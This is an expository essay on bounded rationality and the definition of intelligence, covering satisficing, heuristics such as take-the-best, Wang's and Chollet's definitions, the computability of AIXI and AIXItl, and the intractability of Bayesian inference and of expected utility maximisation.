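Suppose she has four days and receives one offer a day. She cannot return to an offer she has refused, and on the fourth day she must accept the offer she gets. Each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. If she knows all this, she can find the best acceptance price for each day by working back from the end. The fourth day's offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the third day she should accept anything above that. The third day's offer has a 50% chance of being high enough, and it averages $17,500 when it is. Reaching the third day is therefore worth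 0.5 × 17,500 + 0.5 × 15,000 = $16,250, which is the least she should accept on the second day. The same calculation gives $16,953 for the first day. With these acceptance prices, she sells for $17,417 on average.

In an appendix, Simon derives the general rule that the best acceptance price on any day is what the seller can expect to get if she doesn't sell that day and sets her later prices optimally. To apply it, she needs almost complete information about how likely each offer is on every later day. He thinks a seller without this information will start with a high price and adjust it as she watches the offers, rather than calculate probabilities. If she asks for $18,000 on the first day and lowers her price by $1,000 on each of the next two, she sells for $17,312 on average, which is $105 less than she would get with the best prices.

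The rule does this well only because $18,000 was a sensible place to start. If offers ranged from $8,000 to $18,000, the same rule would bring in $14,170 on average, compared with $15,417 for the best policy. Simon's seller might notice after an offer or two that she was asking too much, but she would have little time to learn in four days. Simon says that satisficing can replace optimising provided the minimum can be set reasonably.

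In chess, the reduction is much larger. Simon estimated that a sequence of eight moves by each player allows about 10^24 variations. He tried searching only for a clearly winning position, and dropped a move when he found a reply that spoiled it. In the two middle-game positions he tested, this left fewer than 100 lines to examine. A player who searches this way can choose a good move without showing that it is the best.

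A satisficer can also manage without a common scale. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige may not know how much salary a better climate is worth. They would have to know this to apply expected utility theory, but to satisfice they only need to set a minimum for each. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a review of more than 60 years of research, describes an experiment that tracked people's eyes while they chose between brands of instant noodles. A model with a separate aspiration level for each attribute predicted their behaviour much more closely than one based on expected utility. When people found a packet that met every level, they checked it a little further and stopped.

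### Whether satisficing is maximising with search costs

Economists usually reply that a satisficer is a maximiser once search costs are counted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view goes back to George Stigler's 1961 work on search and remains common. The house sale shows why the view is attractive, since the best policy there is itself a series of aspiration levels. Artinger and colleagues report that optimal search often takes this form. In one well-known problem, an employer interviews candidates in random order, must hire or reject each on the spot, and knows only how each compares with those before. To have the best chance of hiring the best candidate, she should reject the first 37 per cent and then hire the next one who is better than all of them.

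These results show that a maximiser will sometimes behave like a satisficer, but not that people who satisfice are maximising. Simon had already objected that a real chooser generally doesn't know what further search would cost or how to weigh that cost against a better result. Counting the cost of search also makes the problem harder, which leads to the regress of deliberation that Thorstad describes.

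A defender of maximisation can cite Milton Friedman's view that an economic model only has to predict choices, so people need only behave as if they were maximising. Competing models should then be judged by how well they predict. Artinger and colleagues describe a study of the online used-car market in which a standard equilibrium model fitted the average price and the spread of prices. But virtually all the dealers followed a simple rule: set a high price, hold it for a fixed time, then cut it, usually by a fixed amount, until the car sells. This rule predicted how prices changed over time, which the equilibrium model did not. It also explained why a dealer might ask different prices for two nearly identical cars if one had been on sale longer.

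A defender of maximisation can still point out that dealers with more competitors nearby held their prices for a shorter time, as sensible profit-seekers would. The dealers' rule may therefore be well suited to making a profit even if nobody calculated it. Simon would not have objected to this, since he allowed that an aspiration level might adjust rationally and did not regard his view and the maximiser's as opposites.

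What Simon later called *procedural rationality* concerns how an agent decides, including how much effort the procedure takes and how good its results are. A bounded-optimal program could well be a satisficer. The two accounts differ in that Russell and Subramanian require the best procedure the machine can run, while Simon expects that the approximations people use "may not be the best" even among those within their powers. The reply about the effort of searching therefore justifies some satisficing rules, but it lacks support as a claim about what people are doing when they satisfice.

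### When simple rules predict better

In 1957 Simon wrote of people who satisfice because they "have not the wits to maximize". Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) go further in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, arguing that simple rules of thumb, or heuristics, can be more accurate because they ignore information. They reject the traditional view that heuristics save effort but reduce accuracy.

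How well a rule works depends on the environment, and Gigerenzer calls the fit between the two *ecological rationality*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a meadow where insects cover the plants but few are flying. A bird will eat better there by picking insects off the leaves than by chasing them through the air, though neither method is better everywhere.

One of the best-studied rules is *take-the-best*, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described in 1996. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger without knowing their populations. The rule works as follows:

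1. Rank the available clues by how often each, used alone, gives the right answer.
2. Compare the two cities on the best clue.
3. If they differ, choose the city that the clue favours and stop.
4. If they are the same, go to the next clue.

Suppose the clues, from best to worst, are whether a city is the national capital, has a top-division football team, has a university and has an airport. Neither city is the capital, and only the first has a team. The rule picks the first city, even if the second has a university and an airport. A statistical method such as multiple regression would give each clue a weight, add up the weights for each city and might well pick the second.

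Artinger and colleagues report a comparison of regression and take-the-best on 20 data sets, on subjects from school dropout rates to property prices. Regression was more accurate on the cases used to fit it, but take-the-best was more accurate on new ones. Take-the-best's advantage is clearest when there is little data to learn from. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) report that, given a small sample of cities to learn from, take-the-best nearly always beat more elaborate methods at comparing the sizes of the remaining cities. Other researchers found a similar pattern with a neural network.

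*Tallying* is simpler still, because it counts the clues for and against and weights them equally. In a study of early-stage business ventures that Artinger and colleagues cite, a tallying rule classed a venture as promising if it had enough good features and few enough bad ones. The rule was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for a linear model.

The explanation lies in two different ways of being wrong. A method has *bias* if it would be wrong on average even after learning from many different samples. It has *variance* if its answers change a lot from one sample to another. If the errors are squared, then

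average error = bias² + variance + noise,

where the noise is the part that no method can predict. A flexible method has little bias because it can fit almost any pattern, but with few examples it also fits accidents in the data, so its variance is high. Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 10/n after n examples, while a flexible method has no bias and a variance of 60/n. With 10 examples, the simple rule's error is 4 + 1 = 5 and the flexible method's is 6, leaving out the noise. With 50 examples, the errors are 4.2 and 1.2. The simple rule is better up to 12 examples and worse from then on.

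A maximiser can accept all of this, because expected utility theory does not require fitting past data as closely as possible. A person who wants to be right about new cases, has ten examples and knows roughly how the two methods behave should choose the simple rule because it has the higher expected utility. In these comparisons, the simple rule beat regression, a particular statistical method, rather than maximisation itself. AIXI favours simpler hypotheses, so it does not overfit as regression does.

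Gigerenzer's side answers that this assumes knowledge people rarely have. Artinger and colleagues separate *risk*, where the agent knows every possible outcome and its probability, from *uncertainty*, where nobody can list in advance everything that might happen. They agree that optimisation is the standard under risk and that satisficing typically falls short of it. They think the optimal action cannot be determined under uncertainty, and that one can only compare how well different rules perform on new cases. They note that Leonard Savage, whose axioms extended expected utility to an agent's own probabilities, thought his theory unsuited even to planning a picnic.

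This is good advice for someone who has to choose a method today. But a competition needs a way of scoring, and Artinger and colleagues suggest accuracy or profit. Ranking rules by their average score in an environment is very close to how Russell and Subramanian rank programs. The main differences are that Gigerenzer's school tests rules on real data instead of assuming known probabilities, and does not claim that the winner is the best possible rule.

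The agent must also know which rule to use before deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a finding that no simple linear rule did well on all the common test sets, although for almost every set, some simple rule did. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) raises a related complaint about heuristics as a theory of human thought. If researchers can add a new heuristic whenever the old ones fail to explain what people do, it is hard to see what evidence could refute the theory.

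### Insufficient knowledge and resources

Pei Wang, who has spent decades building a general reasoning system, defined intelligence in 1995 as a system's ability "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter, who quote this definition, consider any mention of limited resources either superfluous or wrong. Wang considers the limits essential to the definition because they create the problem that intelligence solves.

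Wang uses "insufficient" to mean more than finite. A pocket calculator has very little memory, but its resources are sufficient for every sum it accepts. Someone worked out the method in advance, and the calculator only carries it out. Wang calls this ordinary computation. A system works with insufficient knowledge and resources if new tasks can arrive at any moment, each with its own time pressure, and can have content that nobody prepared it for. It then has to rely on past experience that may mislead it, and decide which of its many unfinished tasks to spend time on.

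This distinction answers the objection that the limits are unnecessary. Every real machine has limited resources, but many never face a task that exceeds them, so requiring insufficiency does exclude some machines. The distinction also weakens the objection that the limits are wrong. A vastly more powerful computer could still face questions that it lacked the time or knowledge to settle. Only a machine with enough of both for every task would fail to qualify.

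AIXI, the agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, has all the computing power it could use, so it is not intelligent by Wang's definition. Neither is the exhaustive chess program when it has unlimited time. Many people would agree about the chess program, which follows a fixed procedure to the end. AIXI is a harder case because it lacks knowledge of its environment. It seems odd that more time to think should make an agent unintelligent when it still has just as much to learn.

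The maximiser's best reply is to ask what adapting well means. Two systems might work under the same shortages and change with experience, yet one might handle its tasks much better than the other. To rank them, Wang needs some measure of success, and the maximiser already offers one, which is average success over a range of tasks. On this reading, Wang has described when an agent needs intelligence, and the expected score V measures how much it has. Wang could reply that nobody can calculate V, because there is no list of tasks with known probabilities for a system that is open to anything. That is a serious difficulty for measurement, but his own definition still gives no way to compare two intelligent systems.

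### Efficiency in acquiring skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet also separates intelligence from good performance. He calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence". A designer can produce as much skill as she likes at a given task by building in knowledge or supplying practice, and the resulting system may be helpless at anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as a system's efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks. The measure takes account of three things:

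- the system's *priors*, or what it already knows or has built in at the start;
- its *experience*, or how much practice it gets;
- the *generalisation difficulty* of the tasks, or how far they go beyond what the system has already met.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the idea as the ratio of the speed of acquiring skills to the priors, knowledge and experience needed to acquire them. Suppose two programs learn a new board game, starting with only the rules. One reaches the level of a good club player after 200 games and the other after 20,000, so the first is 100 times as efficient at learning this game. A third program plays at the same level from its first game because its designer gave it a huge table of good moves. The table counts among its priors, so the program scores very low even though it needed no practice.

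Chollet's definition lets him deny that the lookup table of AIXI's moves is intelligent, because someone has put nearly all of its skill there in advance. Many people want this answer, but Legg and Hutter cannot give it.

Legg and Hutter offer a partial reply, noting that their measure also favours fast learners. An agent that needs 20,000 games to learn what another learns in 200 loses a lot of reward while learning, so a maximiser already has reason to value efficient learning. This reply works for the first two programs but not the third, which collects even more reward because it has nothing to learn. For a maximiser, built-in knowledge is as good as any other way of succeeding, but Chollet thinks such knowledge hides what one is trying to measure.

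If we divide by priors and experience, however, a tiny program that starts with almost nothing and learns one trivial skill from one example might get a higher ratio than a person, who starts with everything evolution has built into the brain. Legg and Hutter's objection to dividing performance by computing resources applies here too. *On the Measure of Intelligence* reduces the problem by tying each measurement to a stated range of tasks, and recommends comparing general AI with people on a similar set of priors. If two systems start with similar priors and have had a similar amount of experience, the one that has turned them into more skill is more intelligent. This comparison seems sounder than using any ratio to compare very different systems.

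Defining intelligence as efficient learning still leaves out things that people call intelligence. A retired chess master may learn new games slowly yet find chess moves that nobody else in the room can see. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

Chollet also designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, now publishes each system's cost per task beside its score, so readers can distinguish a system that solves most of the puzzles for a few cents each from one that needs many dollars. But the cost is mostly for computing during the test, which is not part of Chollet's definition. A system could be cheap to run because its developers had trained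 it on millions of similar puzzles, but that much training would make it inefficient in Chollet's sense.

### Reasons and ends

Philosophers also object to maximisation for a reason unrelated to computational limits. Suppose two people invest their savings equally well, one to pay for her daughter's operation and the other to withdraw the money in cash and burn it. Expected utility theory rates their choices as equally rational. According to *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, a full account of rationality would also cover whether a person has the right ends and whether the way she came to have them makes sense.

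The theory also leaves out reasons, since an agent can maximise expected utility by luck or habit. We usually expect a rational person to be able to explain what she did and listen to objections. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* describes a proposal by the economist Itzhak Gilboa that includes this expectation. He counts a person's behaviour as rational if she would not want to change it after someone had shown her an analysis of it. Someone caught in a money pump would probably stop trading once she saw the pattern. If she understood it and wanted to carry on, Gilboa would not call her irrational.

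The paper adds that if acting rationally means maximising utility, and "rational" is a term of praise, nobody can act rationally but unethically. It therefore proposes calling agents that merely maximise utility "ethical". This argument is weaker, because one can call a burglar's plan rational and his conduct wrong without contradiction. A good plan may maximise his own utility, but a utilitarian would also count his victims' losses.

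A defender of the maximising account can answer the rest of the complaint by conceding that rationality in the full sense may include having sensible ends. Intelligence does not seem to include this. A swindler can be brilliant, and a chess program designed to lose as quickly as possible might need to be as clever as one designed to win. The objection is then a good reason to distinguish rationality from intelligence, but only a weak reason to deny that intelligence is skill in pursuing whatever ends one has.

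It has more force where finding out what one wants is part of the problem. Simon remarks that a chooser "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". A maximiser can treat this as missing information and get it by tasting the cheese. That works less well for a choice that changes what a person values, such as whether to have a child. She could judge the choice by her present values or by those she would have afterwards, and the instruction to maximise does not determine which. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic and realistic agents behave so differently because they settle this question in opposite ways.

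### Which accounts reject optimal choice

Chollet's definition is the easiest to restate in terms of maximisation. It replaces reward with newly acquired skill and compares systems with similar priors and experience, but it keeps the idea of a best result, since one could still ask which learner would do best under those conditions.

Gigerenzer keeps ordinary measures of success, such as accuracy and profit, but changes what the agent is assumed to know. He rejects calculating an optimum when nobody can list the possible outcomes, and he does not judge decisions by whether they satisfy the consistency axioms. His school still prefers whichever rule scores better on these measures. This preference is compatible with an analysis like Russell and Subramanian's, provided that nobody uses it to claim that a rule is the best possible.

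Simon goes further. His chooser can count as rational even if neither the option chosen nor the procedure used to choose it is the best. He denies that maximisation describes how people decide or that it is a reasonable demand on them, but he keeps it as a standard that an observer may apply from what he calls the "mountain-top of a more complete model".

Only Wang's definition directly conflicts with equating intelligence with optimal choice. An agent with enough knowledge and computing power to always choose optimally would be perfectly rational but, by his definition, have no intelligence.

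## Whether a limited agent can come close to the ideal

Someone who identifies intelligence with perfect rationality can treat it as a limit that agents approach as they get more computing power, even if no real agent reaches it. Chess fits this picture, because an exhaustive search would eventually find the perfect move. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI fits it less easily, because no program can compute its actions. If programs cannot get ever closer to AIXI either, it is hard to see how AIXI could guide the design of real agents.

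### Approaching AIXI

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, hold that an ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable, or it would be useless as a guide to practical research. This means that some program's successive answers eventually settle on the right one, and one can stop the program at any time and use its latest answer.

AIXI is not computable, whichever reference machine defines it. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Someone could then build an environment that contains a copy of the program and gives no reward as long as the agent does what the copy predicts, but full reward forever once the agent does anything else. Because this environment is computable, AIXI gives it some weight from the start, say one in a million. As long as AIXI acts as predicted, it earns nothing and learns to expect nothing, so its expected reward eventually falls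 below one-millionth of the full reward. But departing from the prediction would be worth at least that much, so AIXI would depart, and the program would have predicted its action wrongly.

AIXI as Hutter originally defined it is not limit computable, at least for some reference machines, although some other uncomputable things are. Leike and Hutter identify two causes.

One obstacle is ties between actions. Improving estimates will eventually show which of two actions has the higher value if the values differ, but if they are exactly equal, no finite amount of computing may reveal it. Suppose both are worth 0.6, and a program estimates them first at 0.61 and 0.59, then at 0.599 and 0.601, and so on. The estimates converge on 0.6, but the program's preferred action keeps changing. In 2003 Hutter wrote that a program's outputs could converge on AIXI's exact action, but a tie can prevent this.

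The solution is to accept any action whose value is within a small margin, ε, of the best. A program can then keep its present choice until another action's estimated value is higher by more than a fixed amount. Once the estimates have nearly settled, those for two equally good actions can no longer differ by that much, so the choice settles too. Leike and Hutter add that the margin can shrink towards zero over the agent's life, so the agent loses little value by accepting actions that are only near the best.

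The other cause is the way Hutter defined the value of a policy for an agent with no fixed lifespan. AIXI's environments include programs that may stop producing percepts, which one can think of as the world ending. The original formula counts rewards only in histories that continue for ever. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action earns a reward of 1, after which the world ends. Another earns a small reward, say 0.01, after which the world continues for ever without further rewards. The original formula gives the first action a value of zero, so the agent takes the second and receives 0.01 instead of 1.

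This rule also makes values harder to approximate. If an environment program has not yet produced its next percept, nobody can always tell whether it ever will, so a reward that seems to count may later turn out not to. Leike and Hutter repair this by counting every reward the agent receives, whether or not the world continues. Since rewards are never negative, looking further ahead then never lowers the total. With both repairs, for any reference machine, some limit-computable agent comes within ε of the highest expected reward.

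So the agent does approach AIXI as its computing increases, but only in a weak sense. An observer cannot tell when the program's current action has become good enough, and for some reference machines no computable function bounds how long this takes. Even a thousand times as much computing might not bring the agent any closer. Hutter had already called the convergence too slow to be of direct practical use.

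Most of this difficulty comes from not knowing the environment. If the agent knows the probability of every percept, the world never ends, and later rewards count for less, a program can compute a nearly optimal action by looking a limited number of steps ahead. But with two possible actions and two possible percepts per step, a full search even 90 steps ahead, which was enough for the lookup table of AIXI's moves, would have to examine about 10^54 paths.

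Leike and Hutter's requirement makes sense for an ideal that designers are supposed to approach, but it is less clear that a definition has to meet it. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is like the mathematical definition of randomness, in that nobody can fully test for either property.

### A version with a time limit

Hutter proposed AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, in 2003. It considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle.

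Hutter first considered keeping AIXI's planning method but restricting its mixture to environments that short, fast programs, of length at most l, can simulate. With 2^l times as much computing time, this agent would outperform any brute-force planner that runs in time t. But he points out that a brute-force chess program with a reasonable time limit plays very badly, so the guarantee is weak.

AIXItl searches through agent programs instead. In each cycle, a candidate program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it can go on to earn. Since AIXItl follows the program with the highest estimate, it has to exclude programs that overrate themselves. It works as follows:

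1. Write out every string of a chosen length, l_P bits, and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates the reward it can expect under AIXI's mixture.
2. Keep the programs these proofs are about, except any longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far. If one has not answered after t steps, set its estimate to zero.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate.

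Hutter proves that the estimate behind AIXItl's action is always at least as high as that of any program that meets the limits and has a short enough proof. This result is about justified estimates rather than rewards earned. If one program has a justified estimate of 0.6, and another would earn 0.9 but has a justified estimate of only 0.3, AIXItl follows the first. The second program might resemble a chess master who plays strong moves by feel. Hutter doubts that finding a good action is ever completely separate from justifying it, but he accepts that the justification may not translate into an estimate of reward. He also notes that AIXItl may switch programs in the middle of a game, so that one program has to continue another's plan.

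Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t steps. A limit of 1,000 bits allows a program of 125 characters, about the length of a long sentence, and there are about 10^301 programs of that length. At a millisecond per program, one cycle would take 10^298 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. The set-up takes even longer, on the order of l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

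The factor 2^l stays the same however complex the environment is, so the guarantee resembles asymptotic bounded optimality, which also allows a fixed speed-up. But Russell and Subramanian did not want that speed-up to be enormous. The theorem also does not compare AIXItl with programs that have as much time as it does, which is the comparison a designer needs.

Hutter's example of a coded message shows how much AIXI's definition leaves out by ignoring computation time. In a common form of encryption, anyone who knows a certain large number can encode a message, but decoding it requires that number's two prime factors. The decoding rule is short, so AIXI can learn it from very little information, however long it would take to find the primes. AIXItl could find them during a long enough set-up, but Hutter says no practical set-up would be long enough. He concludes that his theory reduces the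 problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions". Anyone who agrees with Pei Wang that intelligence is a response to limited resources would consider those questions most of the problem.

### Agents smaller than their world

More computing doesn't help if the ideal agent's assumptions about the world are false. AIXI assumes that its true environment is in the class it considers, which contains only environments that a program can at least approximate from below. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains why this assumption can fail when the environment contains other agents. If two AIXIs play chess, each is part of the other's environment. Because AIXI is outside the class, each player's true environment is also outside it. AIXI might still play well, but the theorems that assume the true environment is in the class no longer apply.

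*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) begins with an agent that is physically part of its environment. It uses Conway's Game of Life as an example, a grid of black and white cells in which the colours of a cell and its eight neighbours determine the cell's next colour. With the right starting pattern, the grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of it can be an agent. The size of the patch limits the agent's memory. A patch of ten cells, for example, has 1,024 possible states. If its input stays the same, the agent must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself. It could not carry out a routine of 2,000 different steps, even if that were best. A larger patch could, but it would still be smaller than the grid.

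Lewandowski and colleagues argue that the best use of limited capacity in such a world is to keep adapting. They measure this ability by *interactivity*:

I = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

K is Kolmogorov complexity, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, and behaviour includes both the agent's inputs and its outputs. The second term is the complexity of the future behaviour given the past behaviour. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but largely predictable from its past behaviour. They prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach depends on its capacity, and that an agent trying to maximise a computable version of interactivity does worse if it stops learning.

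Lewandowski and colleagues' result about learning follows largely from how they define the computable version of interactivity. It is the prediction error of a frozen copy of the agent minus the error of the agent as it continues to learn, so it is zero if learning stops. An agent that maximises reward in a simple, stable task can stop learning without losing reward. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent with high interactivity could also learn to earn rewards, but they do not prove it.

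Their experiment bears more directly on whether extra capacity helps. The agent observed only its own actions and tried to keep its interactivity high. Making the policy network deeper increased interactivity considerably when the network was linear, but performance collapsed when the policy was a deep network with a standard non-linear component. Extra capacity may therefore help an agent little if its learning method cannot exploit it.

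### Planning and inference

Most tasks do not require an agent to consider every computable world. A delivery robot, for example, may have a map and know how likely each of its movements is to succeed. If it also always knows its exact situation, it can compute the best plan in time that grows polynomially with the number of possible situations, though that number can be enormous, as it is in chess.

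The problem is much harder if the robot sees only part of its situation, for example because its position sensor is unreliable. Its plan must then depend on everything it has observed. With two possible readings per step and 20 steps, the robot could have any of 1,048,575 observation histories when it chooses a move, and a complete plan gives an action for each. Leike and Hutter cite a proof that deciding whether any plan reaches a given expected reward is *PSPACE-complete*, which makes it at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. These include all problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. The result holds even if the robot's actions only gather information. With no limit on the number of steps, planning under partial observation is undecidable, which means no program can give the right answer in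 every case.

Unless a widely held conjecture is false, these results rule out a fast method that always finds the best plan, but not methods that often find good plans. If later rewards count for less, a program can compute a nearly optimal plan by ignoring the distant future, as with AIXI in a known environment, though this may take a very long time.

Working out what to believe is also hard. The ventilator program that Horvitz and colleagues described estimated the probability of respiratory failure from a *Bayesian network*, which records how the probability of each medical fact depends on a few others. The obvious way to calculate a probability is to add up the probabilities of all the combinations of facts that fit the evidence, but thirty yes-or-no facts have about a billion possible combinations. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, and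 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximate inference is too.

The second result, that even rough estimates are hard to compute, may seem surprising because a rough answer is usually easier to find than an exact one. A logical puzzle with 50 yes-or-no unknowns shows why it holds. The puzzle can be represented as a network in which each unknown is a fair coin toss and one further variable records whether the tosses solve the puzzle. If a fast method could estimate any probability in the network with an error of less than 0.5, it could estimate how likely the first unknown is to be "yes", given that the puzzle is solved. The estimate must be above 0.5 if every solution has "yes" there, because the true probability is then 1, and below 0.5 if every solution has "no". Choosing the answer that the estimate favours therefore never rules out every solution. Fixing that answer and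 repeating the step for each remaining unknown would find a solution, if one exists, after 50 estimates, although there are about 10^15 combinations. A fast method for rough estimates would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and finding solutions to such puzzles is NP-hard.

Cognitive scientists who model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner often respond to the objection that the calculation is intractable by proposing that the mind approximates it, perhaps by sampling. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij reply in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that, for the calculations in existing models, computer scientists have proved that no fast approximation exists either. For example, a program that samples by tossing the puzzle's 50 coins and keeping only the results that solve it may need about 10^15 attempts to get one usable sample.

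Kwisthout and colleagues allow that brains may use sampling or rules of thumb, but they deny that such methods can be both fast and close to the Bayesian answer for every input the models accept. Camara, an economist who works on computation, calls it "almost tautological" that real choices must be tractable. If people make a judgement quickly, a theory in which that judgement requires an intractable calculation must be wrong about either the calculation or the range of cases people can handle.

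"Approximate" can also mean different things. According to Kwisthout (2015), computer scientists usually mean that an algorithm's output is guaranteed to have a value within some bound of the best. He reports that finding the most probable explanation of some evidence is also hard to approximate. Even such a guarantee might not be what a doctor wants. An unrelated diagnosis with a probability of 0.30 is almost as probable as the best one at 0.31, but it may lead to the wrong treatment.

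### Which utility functions an agent can maximise

Choosing can be intractable even for an agent that knows all the relevant probabilities. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) considers an agent that makes many decisions at once, such as a shopper filling a basket. Camara calls a rule for choosing tractable if it is fast in the same sense, relative to the length of the menu's description. A short description can list forty decisions with two options each, which allow about a trillion combinations.

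One of his examples is a person who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. Suppose she must choose between two suppliers for each of 40 kinds of fruit, and each supplier delivers only in certain kinds of weather. All kinds of weather are equally likely, and she wants at least one fruit to arrive in as many of them as possible. She cannot judge a supplier by itself, because its value depends on which weather her other suppliers cover.

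If she could always find the best combination quickly, she could also quickly solve an NP-hard problem, which is to satisfy as many as possible of a list of conditions such as "A or not B". Each fruit stands for a letter, its two suppliers stand for "true" and "false", and each kind of weather stands for a condition. In the weather for "A or not B", only A's "true" supplier and B's "false" supplier deliver. The best combination of suppliers then satisfies the most conditions.

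Camara proves a much more general result. It assumes that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, which 88 per cent of theoretical computer scientists believed in a 2018 poll. If an agent treats its decisions as interchangeable, it can tractably maximise expected utility only if its utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each decision:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

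For an investor who cares only about total income, this means being neutral towards risk, so she values a guaranteed £50 exactly as much as a 50% chance of £100.

Decisions that are not interchangeable can partly depend on each other. Someone choosing between Los Angeles and Chicago will value snow boots differently in each city, but for a given city she can choose boots, petrol and other products separately. With two cities and 20 products, each in two versions, she can make 80 evaluations and then choose the city with the better total. Comparing every combination would take about two million evaluations.

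Camara shows how sparse such connections must be. He represents each decision as a point and draws a line between any two decisions whose values depend on each other. He then considers the largest group of points, all connected to one another, that can be formed by deleting points and merging connected ones. If expected utility maximisation is tractable, the size of this group grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions, a property he calls *Hadwiger separability*. The proof assumes a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP and allows the agent some preparation once it knows how long the menu's description is. Conversely, he proves that an agent can tractably maximise any utility function with this property if it can calculate the function efficiently and each decision's options stay open whatever it chooses elsewhere.

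An agent whose real objective lacks this property could consistently maximise some other utility function that is tractable, but this can go badly wrong. Suppose someone will draw a number from 1 to 100, and an agent must first make 98 bets on the result. In the first, it can bet on 1 or on the pair 99 and 100, which wins if either number is drawn. In the second, it can bet on 2 or on the same pair, and so on up to 98. Each winning bet pays £1, and the agent's objective is the expected square root of its total winnings.

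An agent that considers each decision separately prefers two chances of winning to one, so it bets on 99 and 100 every time. This gives it a 2 per cent chance of winning £98, which is worth 0.02 × √98, or about 0.20. Another agent takes the decisions in order and picks whichever bet adds more value to the bets it already has. It also begins with 99 and 100, but a second bet on those numbers would add only 0.02 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.008, whereas a bet on a new number adds 0.01. It therefore bets on new numbers from then on and reaches 0.99, the highest possible value.

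The first agent's share of the best possible value approaches zero as the number of decisions grows. Camara proves, assuming a similar conjecture, that every tractable rule satisfying the expected utility axioms has the same weakness for a class of objectives that includes this one. The second agent uses a *greedy* rule, which always achieves at least half of the best possible value. This rule violates the Archimedean axiom because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones.

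This result weakens Omohundro's argument that a self-improving system has reason to remove its inconsistencies. A limited agent that made its choices fully consistent could end up with far less of what it wants. It might do better to keep the greedy rule and accept some risk of exploitation.

### Rare worst cases, structure and shortcuts

Defenders of the ideal can reply that these theorems concern the worst cases, which may be rare. If one in a thousand combinations solves the 50-unknown puzzle, a sampling program needs about a thousand attempts to find a solution. Sampling also works well when the evidence is not too surprising, as in many everyday judgements. But the theorems do not establish how often agents actually meet the worst cases. People also create some hard cases deliberately. Encryption depends on their being able to do so whenever they want, and a chess player tries to steer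 the game into positions that her opponent finds difficult.

Camara similarly concedes that his results limit how an agent chooses across all possible menus and imply nothing about any single one, because a program can store the best choice for any particular menu. An agent that meets only a few kinds of menu might therefore choose perfectly from all of them. He objects that storing exceptions makes the program slower, and that someone has to explain why those menus deserve priority over others. It seems fair to ask an economist who assumes that people maximise for that explanation, but a designer who knows where the agent will work can often provide one.

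Environments may also have a structure that makes calculation easy. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that exact inference is tractable if each fact has only a few possible values and the network has low *tree-width*, a measure of how far its connections depart from a simple branching pattern. Suppose 30 yes-or-no facts form a chain in which each depends directly only on the one before. A program can find the probability of the last fact by working along the chain, with four multiplications for each of the 29 links, or 116 in total, even though the facts have about a billion possible combinations. Kwisthout adds that researchers know less about which conditions make approximate inference tractable.

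This is a better reply than an appeal to approximation alone, because it identifies a property one can look for in a task. It also means that the agent can no longer deal equally well with every possible world. If the world lacks the required structure, a designer can still simplify the agent's model by leaving out weak connections. The agent will then calculate the right answer for the model, which may be the wrong answer for the world. A medical program that treats two related diseases as independent could make the same mistake about every patient who has both.

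A third possibility is that an agent can behave well without the intractable calculation. The ventilator program only has to determine whether the probability of failure is above 0.25, so it need not distinguish 0.4 from 0.9. For most patients, a rough rule may be enough. In the worst case, however, even this is NP-hard, because a fast method would solve the logical puzzle as before. A fast rule for all patients must therefore sometimes be wrong, unless the cases have some structure that it can use or P = NP.

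It is therefore doubtful that the rule approximates the Bayesian ideal. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, considers it mistaken to say that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality, given a reasonable understanding of approximation. A rule that gives the right recommendation for 95 per cent of patients may be extremely useful, but its probability estimates for the rest could be far off. A faster machine might treat more patients without correcting any of those estimates.

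## Rational belief and choice without knowing every consequence

The ventilator program may have every fact it needs to calculate the probability of respiratory failure and still lack the time to do so. Expected utility theory does not account for this because it assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Real agents are often unsure of things that follow from their beliefs. Several researchers have tried to replace the assumption with a requirement that a program could meet.

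### A bet on a distant digit of pi

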